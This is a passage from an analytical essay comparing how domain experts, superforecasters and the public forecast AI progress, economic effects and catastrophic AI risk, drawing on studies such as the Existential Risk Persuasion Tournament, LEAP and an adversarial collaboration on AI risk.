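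Listing many routes to an outcome can make a forecast too high, just as listing many steps can make it too low. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes this error. If someone names ten independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe and gives each a modest-sounding 5% chance, the chance of at least one is about 40%. If each should have been 1%, the chance is just under 10%. Better-informed panels might improve the individual numbers, but the organisers usually choose the list before any panel sees it.

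## Do specialists forecast better than generalists in their own field?

A matched design assumes that whoever knows most about a step will forecast it best. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing this assumption on politics and economics in the 1980s. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers tens of thousands of forecasts by 284 people who advised or commented on these subjects for a living. They were about as accurate on topics they followed only casually as on their own specialties. They beat undergraduates who had read a short briefing, but lost to simple statistical rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue.

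A little knowledge therefore helped, but further knowledge added almost nothing and may even have made some people's forecasts worse. Tetlock found that people who explained events through one big idea made especially poor long-range forecasts about their own specialty. Perhaps knowing more gave them more material for defending the idea.

In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Mark Burgman and colleagues asked specialists to predict how well they and their peers would answer questions from their field, and then gave them the questions. The specialists largely agreed about who would do well. They expected more of people with experience and high standing, the signs organisers usually use to recognise an expert. These expectations predicted the scores poorly. An organiser who gives each step to its most eminent specialists may therefore gain less than expected, which is one reason some engineering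 studies weight experts by their answers to test questions.

Neither result settles whether specialists forecast AI better than generalists. Good newspapers cover elections and wars in detail, but until recently they reported very little about how companies train AI systems, so specialists may have had a larger advantage in forecasting AI. Generalists' skill may also be narrower than it looks. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, says that subject experts often forecast poorly in their own area, but also that superforecasters who excel in one domain do not necessarily excel in another.

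### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the two groups directly in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. The results include answers from 88 superforecasters, so accounts that reverse the two numbers must be wrong. The participants debated 59 questions, many with several parts or dates. The institute later counted 172 questions, apparently by treating these separately.

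Everyone first forecast alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers then put superforecasters and experts into separate online groups, where they talked and forecast again. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated and made another forecast. In the fourth and last stage, participants saw another team's reasoning and could revise their answers once more.

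The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. They could not wait until 2100 to reward the long-run forecasts, so they scored people on how well they predicted other participants' answers. They also gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. After four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views, even though both had an incentive to share their best arguments.

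The size of the gap depends partly on who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a prominent concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. If worried experts were more likely to accept the invitation, 3% overstates what the profession as a whole believes. The background material may also have influenced the answers. It listed seven earlier forecasts and surveys on AI risk, four of which gave exactly 5%. However, one superforecaster later wrote that many of the others dismissed recent AI progress as the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before.

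Participants also complained about careless forecasts. One recalled people giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. The medians limit the effect of a few such answers, but they cannot correct for a group in which many people barely thought about a question.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* concluded that superforecasters and domain experts had performed about equally well overall on the 38 of 172 questions that had known outcomes by mid-2025. Those 38 questions covered AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

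The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the differences were not statistically significant. On a bell curve, a gap that size would move a person from the middle to about the 57th percentile. Educated members of the public, by contrast, scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

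This looks much like Tetlock's result. Both kinds of forecaster clearly beat people without special knowledge or skill, but the typical individual in the tournament could not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Such rules do well on these questions, as does anyone who answers "probably not", so the results are little evidence of whether a specialist would notice the rare break in a trend.

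Combining forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing between the groups. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, which is more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. There was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. This suggests that a matched study with only two or three distinguished specialists on a step could lose more accuracy by combining so few forecasts than it gains from their knowledge.

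The groups tied overall, but not on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress.

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (problems from mathematics contests) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exams from high school to postgraduate level) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
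| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on all four, but neither group did well. If we treat the Olympiad result as a yes-or-no question, the experts' Brier score is 0.84 and the superforecasters' is 0.95. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50%.

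Earlier forecasts of the same benchmarks had also been too low. *AI forecasting two years in* discusses forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned in 2021. A year later, the actual scores reached levels the forecasters had considered very unlikely. Steinhardt admits that he and the other experts had also expected lower scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from this exercise that AI experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated progress.

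### Why the lead on AI is weak evidence

The table is weak evidence that AI researchers should answer the capability step. It has only four results, and they are closely related because all four reflect LLMs improving much faster than most people had expected in 2022.

The experts gave the MATH result 2.3 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, and the ratios for the other three results are 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios. If all four reflect a single surprise, the evidence is closer to 3 to 1, the typical ratio for one question. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, since a model could have done well on exams and still failed at the Olympiad.

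The climate questions suggest another explanation for the lead. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the domain experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. In both cases the experts expected more technical progress than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts were less accurate.

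Experts who simply tend to expect rapid progress would look well informed about AI and badly informed about hydrogen. They might have this tendency because people who believe in a technology are more likely to work on it. The tournament cannot distinguish the tendency from real insight, because AI happened to be the field where progress was fast. If LLMs had stalled in 2023, the superforecasters would probably have been more accurate on AI as well.

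Timing can also favour people who expect fast progress. The Olympiad question asked in which year AI would win gold, so it could be scored as soon as AI succeeded. Had AI still been failing in 2025, the question would have remained open, and people who had expected an early success would not have received their final score until much later. Scoring only milestones that have already been reached always favours the people who expected them soon. This is less of a problem for the three benchmark questions, because they asked for scores at fixed dates.

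Whatever the reason for the lead, it applies only to the first step of a risk forecast. A researcher who is good at predicting exam scores may be no better at predicting whether terrorists will use an AI system or how many people an attack would kill. The four results don't cover those later steps.

More recent forecasts of AI benchmarks have been closer. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, reviews a survey whose median forecasts were about right for two difficult tests, one of AI research engineering and one of mathematics, and fairly close for two others. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI suspects that some people ignored the existing trend and reasoned from how hard the test sounded. If so, they could have corrected the error by extending the trend line, which takes very little expertise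 in AI or forecasting.

### Does short-run accuracy help with long-run risk?

The XPT's organisers hoped to use the short-run results to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust. They sorted participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

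This undermines two common arguments, although 38 questions could easily be too few to detect a modest relationship. One is that the superforecasters' 0.38% must be closer to the truth because of their record. The other is that the experts' 3% must be closer because they predicted progress on AI benchmarks better than the superforecasters did.

This may be partly because, as Karger and colleagues noticed, the participants who worried most about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Two people can therefore agree about 2024 and disagree completely about 2100, so the events of 2024 will not show which of them is right about 2100. The same participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was about long-range AI risk. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely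 to be embarrassed by the outcome.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls the use of track records on long-horizon questions an open problem, and recommends regular tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. The XPT will provide a somewhat longer test in 2030, when its next large group of questions resolves. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts gave it 9%.

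### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer project, LEAP, which allows a finer comparison because it distinguishes between kinds of expert. The panel has answered monthly surveys since June 2025. It began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. About a quarter of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

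LEAP is an all-steps design, so economists forecast benchmark scores and computer scientists forecast how quickly businesses will adopt AI. If expertise mattered a great deal, we would expect the groups to disagree, but they hardly did in the first three surveys. The researchers compared pairs of expert groups 408 times on questions about AI progress and found a statistically significant difference in 32 comparisons (7.8%), while chance alone would produce about 5%.

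Reassigning the capability questions from the economists to the computer scientists would therefore have changed few of the group forecasts. The similar forecasts don't show that the economists know as much about AI. Everyone on the panel may rely on the same published trends and news, in which case the forecasts would agree whether they were right or wrong. Experts disagreed much more within the groups than between them. Across all the questions that let people express their uncertainty, differences between individual experts accounted for 51% of the total variation, and each person's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

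The superforecasters differed from the experts slightly more. Their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of cases, but they predicted less progress in 26% and more in 4%. The median expert thought that driverless vehicles would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 8%. The superforecasters predicted more progress on drugs, expecting those discovered with AI to bring in 45% of the sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the experts expected 25%.

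These figures describe what the groups believe, and there appear to be no published scores yet comparing the accuracy of the four kinds of expert. One early result repeats the pattern from the XPT. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI model would solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a difficult programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within a few weeks of the survey closing, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

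The result is less precise than it sounds, because a score of 33% meant solving five of 15 problems. Still, the question will resolve at 33% or higher, so the experts' 2026 forecast was far too low. Not all the generalists trailed the experts, since a quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

Superforecasters have since moved closer to the experts' view of AI's importance. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040, using a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap halved within nine months. That might mean the experts had been right earlier, or just that both groups reacted to the same news and the superforecasters rose more because they started lower.

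### The Millennium Prize forecast

In its second survey, which ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025, LEAP asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics" by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, only one of which had been solved at the time.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the computer scientists, industry staff, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and public all gave largely similar answers. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20.4% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and the median superforecaster gave 20.5% by 2030. Individuals differed much more than the groups did. A quarter of the experts thought the chance by 2030 was at least 50%, and another quarter thought it was 10% or less.

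AI helped solve two of the problems within 15 months. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain proof-checking software, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

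The survey counted a solution only if there were credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that somebody had found one. If humans had found it with AI's help, a majority of five specialists also had to agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Without a credible report from the institute, the answer would be "no" even if AI had produced a proof, so a proof alone does not show that every group failed badly.

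The institute's prize rules require at least two years between a solution's publication and its acceptance. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also worked on LEAP, looked these rules up. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gave only 2% for 2027, because somebody would have had to publish a solution before the end of 2025. But he gave 40% for 2030, twice the median, and 80% for 2040.

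If the prize rules decide the question, solutions published in autumn 2026 cannot count before autumn 2028. The answer for 2027 would then be "no", and Mayland's 2% would score 0.0004, better than the median expert's 0.01. If the question had been only whether AI would help to find a proof, Mayland would score 0.96, worse than the expert's 0.81, but that comparison would be unfair because Mayland was not trying to answer that question. The difference between the two cases shows that a generalist can beat specialists by reading the rules closely, without knowing more about mathematics or AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute could also acknowledge a proof before awarding the prize, which might be enough to make the answer "yes" sooner.

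The written explanations are more revealing than the medians. One mathematician on the panel wrote that the current generation of AI seemed unable to do this sort of creative work at all. That may have been true of the models available in August 2025, but it was a poor guide to the following year's models. Mayland, a generalist with no special insight into the mathematics, relied mostly on judging how seriously to take a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company was close to solving one of the problems. Mayland's forecast was closer, although a different company published the first solution.

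These are two individuals, and plenty of experts gave high probabilities too. But the example makes it harder to say who the specialist on this step was. A mathematician knows how hard the problems are, an AI researcher knows how fast the models are improving, and an employee of a leading company may know about unannounced results. An organiser who chose mathematicians because the question was about mathematics could have picked the wrong profession.

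### Biologists forecasting an AI capability

Specialists can misjudge a forecasting step that falls outside their own field. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which the Forecasting Research Institute released in July 2025, the biology and biosecurity experts who estimated the risk of an epidemic also forecast when an LLM would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems. Most expected this to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, had already done it by the time the study appeared.

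The mistake probably affected the risk estimates too. The median expert estimated that the risk would be five times higher if LLMs had reached this and several other capabilities. Anyone who thought the capability was at least five years away had little reason to factor that higher figure into their estimate of the current risk.

This is a good argument for matching. The biologists could have estimated the danger assuming the capability existed, and people who follow AI closely could have estimated when it would arrive. The second group may not have got the date right, though. The superforecasters in the study also expected the capability too late, and the AI experts in the XPT had given AI less than a one in ten chance of Olympiad gold by 2025. A test of the new model finally corrected the date. After that, nobody needed a forecast of this capability, but the biologists' estimate of what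 would follow from it was still useful.

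## On which steps do the groups disagree?

Giving a step to one group instead of another changes the forecast only if the groups would answer it differently. Two recent studies help show where they would. Both used an all-steps design, with separate questions about AI's capabilities and about the consequences. Most of the outcomes are still years away, so we can't tell from either study which group is right.

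### Would AI research speed up AI progress?

In August 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a pilot survey it had run with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated how likely AI progress was to accelerate and how likely extreme events would be if it did.

The survey measured progress by "effective compute", which combines the computing power behind a model with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants gave the probability of a threefold acceleration, in which effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

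The median expert gave this acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When participants assumed that AI was outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so most of the gap disappeared. The superforecasters' main doubt seems to have been whether AI would become that good at research.

Both groups learned little from another assumption, that AI would beat people on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take about a day, because many participants already expected this by 2027. When they imagined an expert panel agreeing that AI could replace human researchers, the expert group thought an acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. So whether the groups agree on this step depends on how the organisers word the condition.

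The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. Participants considered four extreme events, including global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, so the gap remained.

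These answers come from only 18 people, and METR warns that some of the medians are fragile because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude. Suppose eight people say 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. Their median is 20%, but replacing the last person with someone who says 1% lowers it to 7.5%. METR also does not consider the eight experts representative of AI experts in general. All had some experience forecasting AI trends, and only one had a doctorate in computer science.

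### The second step decides the result

The next table combines the two groups' answers in a chain of two steps. The probabilities for the first step are the medians from the pilot. Those for the second are invented, but to fit the pattern in the survey, each group's estimate of an extreme event roughly doubles if there is an acceleration.

| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | Extreme event, given the acceleration | Product |
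|---|---|---|
| Experts, 20% | Experts, 40% | 8% |
| Superforecasters, 8% | Experts, 40% | 3.2% |
| Experts, 20% | Superforecasters, 1% | 0.2% |
| Superforecasters, 8% | Superforecasters, 1% | 0.08% |

Switching groups changes the product by a factor of 2.5 at the first step and 40 at the second. The experts gave the higher answer at both steps, so the mixed products fall between the unmixed ones, unlike those for Carlsmith's chain. In a matched study of this chain, the choice of panel would matter fairly little for the first step, but for the second it would largely determine the result.

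It is not obvious who should be on that panel. The eight experts knew about AI, but whether the world can double its energy consumption in a year also depends on how quickly people can build power stations and the machines that would use the electricity. Energy engineers probably know more about this than either group in the pilot.

Part of the gap may come from the groups understanding a threefold acceleration differently. The experts generally took it to imply AGI, which they expected to change energy consumption massively, while the superforecasters were split on whether it implied AGI. In the example, this could explain only a small part of the gap. If the superforecasters thought an acceleration had a 50% chance of bringing AGI, and otherwise agreed with the experts that AGI would make an extreme event 40% likely, their answer to the second step would be at least 20%, not 1%.

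Judging by the written explanations, the rest of the gap seems to come from many superforecasters' doubt that even AGI would cause such events. They expected technical and physical barriers to slow AGI down and people to intervene. That disagreement would have remained even if everyone had been told whether to assume AGI.

### Five groups and three scenarios

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) covers less extreme outcomes with a much larger sample. Karger and colleagues analysed answers collected between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants took eight hours on average. Most of the results combine the industry and policy groups as "AI experts".

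The three scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, it can complete about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can complete almost all such jobs that would take up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, no freelance software engineer can outperform AI, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or days. The scenarios exclude by design how widely people use these systems, so slow adoption belongs to the second step, the effect on the economy.

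Each scenario's probability was an estimate of how likely a future panel of experts was to choose that scenario as the best match for the world in 2030. The table shows the answers for the rapid scenario, with the range of the middle half of each group's answers in brackets. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025.

| Group | Average probability of rapid scenario | Median annual growth, 2045–2049, if rapid | Median participation in 2050, if rapid |
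|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 3.5% (3.0–4.5%) | 55% (50–60%) |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 5.3% (3.1–10.0%) | 54% (44–61%) |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 4.0% (2.6–5.0%) | 55% (36–60%) |
| General public | 18.1% | 4.5% (3.1–7.0%) | 58% (50–63%) |

The groups gave similar probabilities for the rapid scenario, perhaps partly because the researchers told participants that an earlier panel of experts had expected, on average, 22% of the future judges to choose it. The groups differed more on long-run growth, but their ranges still overlap a great deal. A quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 3.1% or less, which is below the economists' median.

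The researchers also checked each person's answers for contradictions. Someone who expects growth of 2%, 3% and 4% in the three scenarios cannot consistently expect 5% overall, since one of the three must happen. The researchers asked the experts and superforecasters to review such answers and other suspicious ones, such as forecasts that did not rise or fall steadily from the slow scenario to the rapid one. They then excluded only the answers in which the overall forecast was still outside the range of the three scenario forecasts. For participation in 2050, this removed 9 of the 69 economists and 143 of the 401 members of the public, whom they had not asked to revise their answers. The medians changed little.

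To make a matched forecast, we can weight the economists' median growth forecast for each scenario by the AI experts' average probability for that scenario. The same calculation with the economists' own probabilities gives annual growth of 2.6% in 2045–2049 (0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.8% + 0.140 × 3.5%).

| Scenario probabilities | Growth forecasts | Annual growth, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | Economists | 2.6% |
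| AI experts | Economists | 2.6% |
| Economists | AI experts | 3.6% |
| AI experts | AI experts | 3.7% |

Matching gives almost exactly the same forecast as asking only the economists. As in the pilot, the result depends much more on who answers the second step. When asked directly for overall growth, the AI experts gave a median forecast of 3.0%, again different from the result of combining medians, which was much higher at 3.7%.

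### Where the variation comes from

Karger and colleagues also measured how much each part contributed to the spread of forecasts within each group by decomposing the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If we chose a scenario at random according to the group's probabilities, then a person, and then an outcome from the range that person considers possible, the outcome would vary from draw to draw for four reasons. The table shows how much each contributes among the economists.

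| Source of variation | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2050 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the economy in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

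Most of the variation comes from uncertainty rather than disagreement. For growth to 2030, the two kinds of disagreement together account for 16.4% of the variation, and almost all of that is about what AI would do to the economy. The other groups show the same pattern.

Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a popular summary of the study, makes disagreement about AI capabilities look more important than it was. It quotes a statement that such disagreement accounts for 5.2% of the variance. That figure combines the last two rows of the table, and nearly all of it is each person's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

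The economists disagreed about AI progress despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability of about 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. This disagreement has little effect on the growth forecast because they expected growth to be fairly similar in each scenario. The median economist expected growth of 3.3% a year to 2030 in the rapid scenario, about one percentage point more than across the other two. Raising the probability of the rapid scenario from 7% to 20% therefore adds only about 0.1 percentage points to expected growth. If growth in the rapid scenario were 30% a year, the same change would add about 3.6 points. A group that expected explosive growth could therefore get a very different decomposition even if it disagreed about AI capabilities as much as these economists did.

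Some choices in the method also make disagreement about capabilities look smaller. The researchers had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios, so a dispute over which of those two is more likely counts as disagreement about the economy. Correcting this would probably reassign only one or two percentage points of the variance in growth to 2030, because the economists' medians for the two scenarios were close (2.0% and 2.6%). They also capped growth at 10% when measuring the spread, although some experts forecast much more.

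Participants may also have imagined different AI systems when reading the same scenario. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this would make some disagreement about capabilities look like disagreement about economics, but they think the effect was small. In their written explanations, participants who departed from the descriptions usually did so in the same way, assuming faster progress on mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

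### Which economists?

The decomposition was done separately for each group, so it cannot show how far apart the groups are. Pooling their forecasts gives some idea. The standard deviation of the growth forecasts for 2050, which includes each person's own uncertainty, was 2.17 percentage points among economists, 2.29 among AI experts, and 2.24 for the two groups combined. If economists and AI experts had held sharply different views, the combined forecasts would have had a wider spread than either group's alone.

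Economists can differ much more among themselves than they do from AI experts. In the rapid scenario, 16 of 66 economists expected growth of at least 5% a year to 2030. Those of the 16 who also forecast participation in that scenario gave a median of 46.6% for 2050, compared with 58% for the other economists. These medians differ by more than 11 percentage points, while those for economists and AI experts differ by only one. Splitting the economists by how likely they thought rapid progress was gives a much smaller gap, with medians of 56% and 54.3%.

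Weighting the economists' answers changed one of their medians more than replacing them with AI experts would have. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts of all kinds, and only 147 completed the survey. Junior and European economists were overrepresented, so the researchers gave more weight to the others. This lowered the economists' median for participation in 2050 under rapid progress from 58% to 55%. When members of the LEAP panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, the median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the median in the original sample. The later date may explain part of that difference.

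Economists can disagree widely even when they use the same model. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers that put different assumptions into one formula. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points, at least seven times as much.

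So even if the organisers assign the second step to economists, the result will still depend on which economists they invite. Long-run growth under rapid progress is a partial exception, because the economists' and AI experts' medians differ by 1.8 percentage points, slightly more than the range covered by the middle half of the economists' answers. But the middle half of the AI experts' answers spans almost seven points, so if the organisers chose AI experts instead, the result would depend even more on which ones they invited.

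### Evidence that capabilities divide people

The economist Tom Cunningham reached the opposite conclusion in 2025 after collecting published forecasts of AI's effect on growth. He argued that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about economics. Some well-known differences fit this view. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by 0.71% over ten years with Anton Korinek's scenarios, in which the economy grows by up to 18% a year. Korinek's most extreme scenario assumes AGI, while Acemoglu's estimate concerns much more limited AI, so the two forecasts are conditional on different levels of AI capability.

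Other disputes are clearly about the second step. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. They still consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AI could bring growth of 10% to 15%. Moll and Imas would probably accept much of his forecast for the technology, but not his economic forecast.

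*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports an Anthropic survey in which the company's staff and US adults differed widely on what they expected AI to be able to do. 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. But in both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

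These results are compatible with those of Karger and colleagues, because people at one leading AI company may differ from the public about capabilities even if economists mostly disagree with each other about effects. The staff of one company are also a narrower group than the AI experts in the economic survey, nearly half of whom were policy researchers. If Karger and colleagues had recruited all their AI experts from leading companies, they might have found a wider gap on the first step. The choice of AI experts can therefore matter as much as the choice of economists.

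### Extreme events and economic averages

In both the pilot and the economic survey, participants disagreed more about the consequences of advanced AI than about its arrival. This disagreement followed group lines in the pilot, where the two groups' medians for extreme events differed by a factor of at least 36, but not in the economic survey, where the groups' forecasts overlapped heavily.

The most likely reason is that they asked about different things. Two people can give the same median growth forecast of 2.5% a year while one puts the chance of economic collapse at 0.1% and the other at 10%. Karger and colleagues also asked for the 10th and 90th percentiles, the values that a person thinks the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below or exceeding, but these reveal little about events that most participants think are much less than 10% likely. Karger and colleagues report that some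 economists mentioned war, social collapse and existential risk in their written explanations, but the growth forecasts do not show how likely those economists thought these were.

Economic questions also have a long historical record. Participants in the economic survey saw decades of past growth figures beside each question, and the researchers suspect that some kept their forecasts too close to those figures. No comparable record exists for global energy consumption doubling in a year, so people must rely more on their general view of how suddenly the world can change. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two sides may disagree because of such starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI.

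The small sample may have exaggerated the pilot's gap, but a few odd answers cannot explain all of it. The medians imply that at least four of the eight experts gave more than 18% for each event, and at least five of the ten superforecasters gave less than 0.5%. The much larger Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also found a wide gap on human extinction caused by AI. The choice between AI experts and superforecasters is therefore likely to matter far more for forecasts of catastrophe than the economic survey alone suggests.

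## What did adversarial collaboration on AI risk find?

AI experts and superforecasters may disagree about catastrophe because each group knows facts that the other does not. If so, it would make sense to match each step to the group that knows the relevant facts. But if the groups differ in their general outlook on risk, they will bring that outlook to any step they answer. The Forecasting Research Institute investigated this in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which people who disagree settle on questions and evidence that could change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give the full results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and *Risk Analysis* published their article *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* in 2025.

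### The two camps

The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where neither side had persuaded the other. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well. The organisers began their search for concerned participants with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and expected these participants to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%.

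The adversarial collaboration defined existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stayed below a million or yearly output stayed below $1 trillion. Unlike Carlsmith's definition, this one leaves out futures in which people permanently lose power to AI but survive in large numbers.

The participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing on an online forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other camp. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned camp's fell from 25% to 20%.

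The debate itself explains little of this change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited growing attention to AI risk from governments and the public after GPT-4's release. Another went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures where AI takes over but does not immediately wipe people out. A panel asked about "AI takeover" would have counted those futures too.

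Adversarial collaborations often end without a clear change of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in one. About 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said that they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

### Had they misunderstood each other?

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for worrying about AI, while others suspected that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. To test these suspicions, Rosenberg and colleagues asked all the participants to name the best arguments on both sides.

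The lists matched well. Sceptics could explain the arguments that nobody knows how to control the aims of a very capable system and that competition discourages caution. Concerned participants could explain the arguments that killing everyone is hard and that many things would have to go wrong first. This is moderate evidence that the disagreement was not a simple misunderstanding, although some participants still felt that the other camp had misunderstood them. People can also summarise an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

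### How to score a crux

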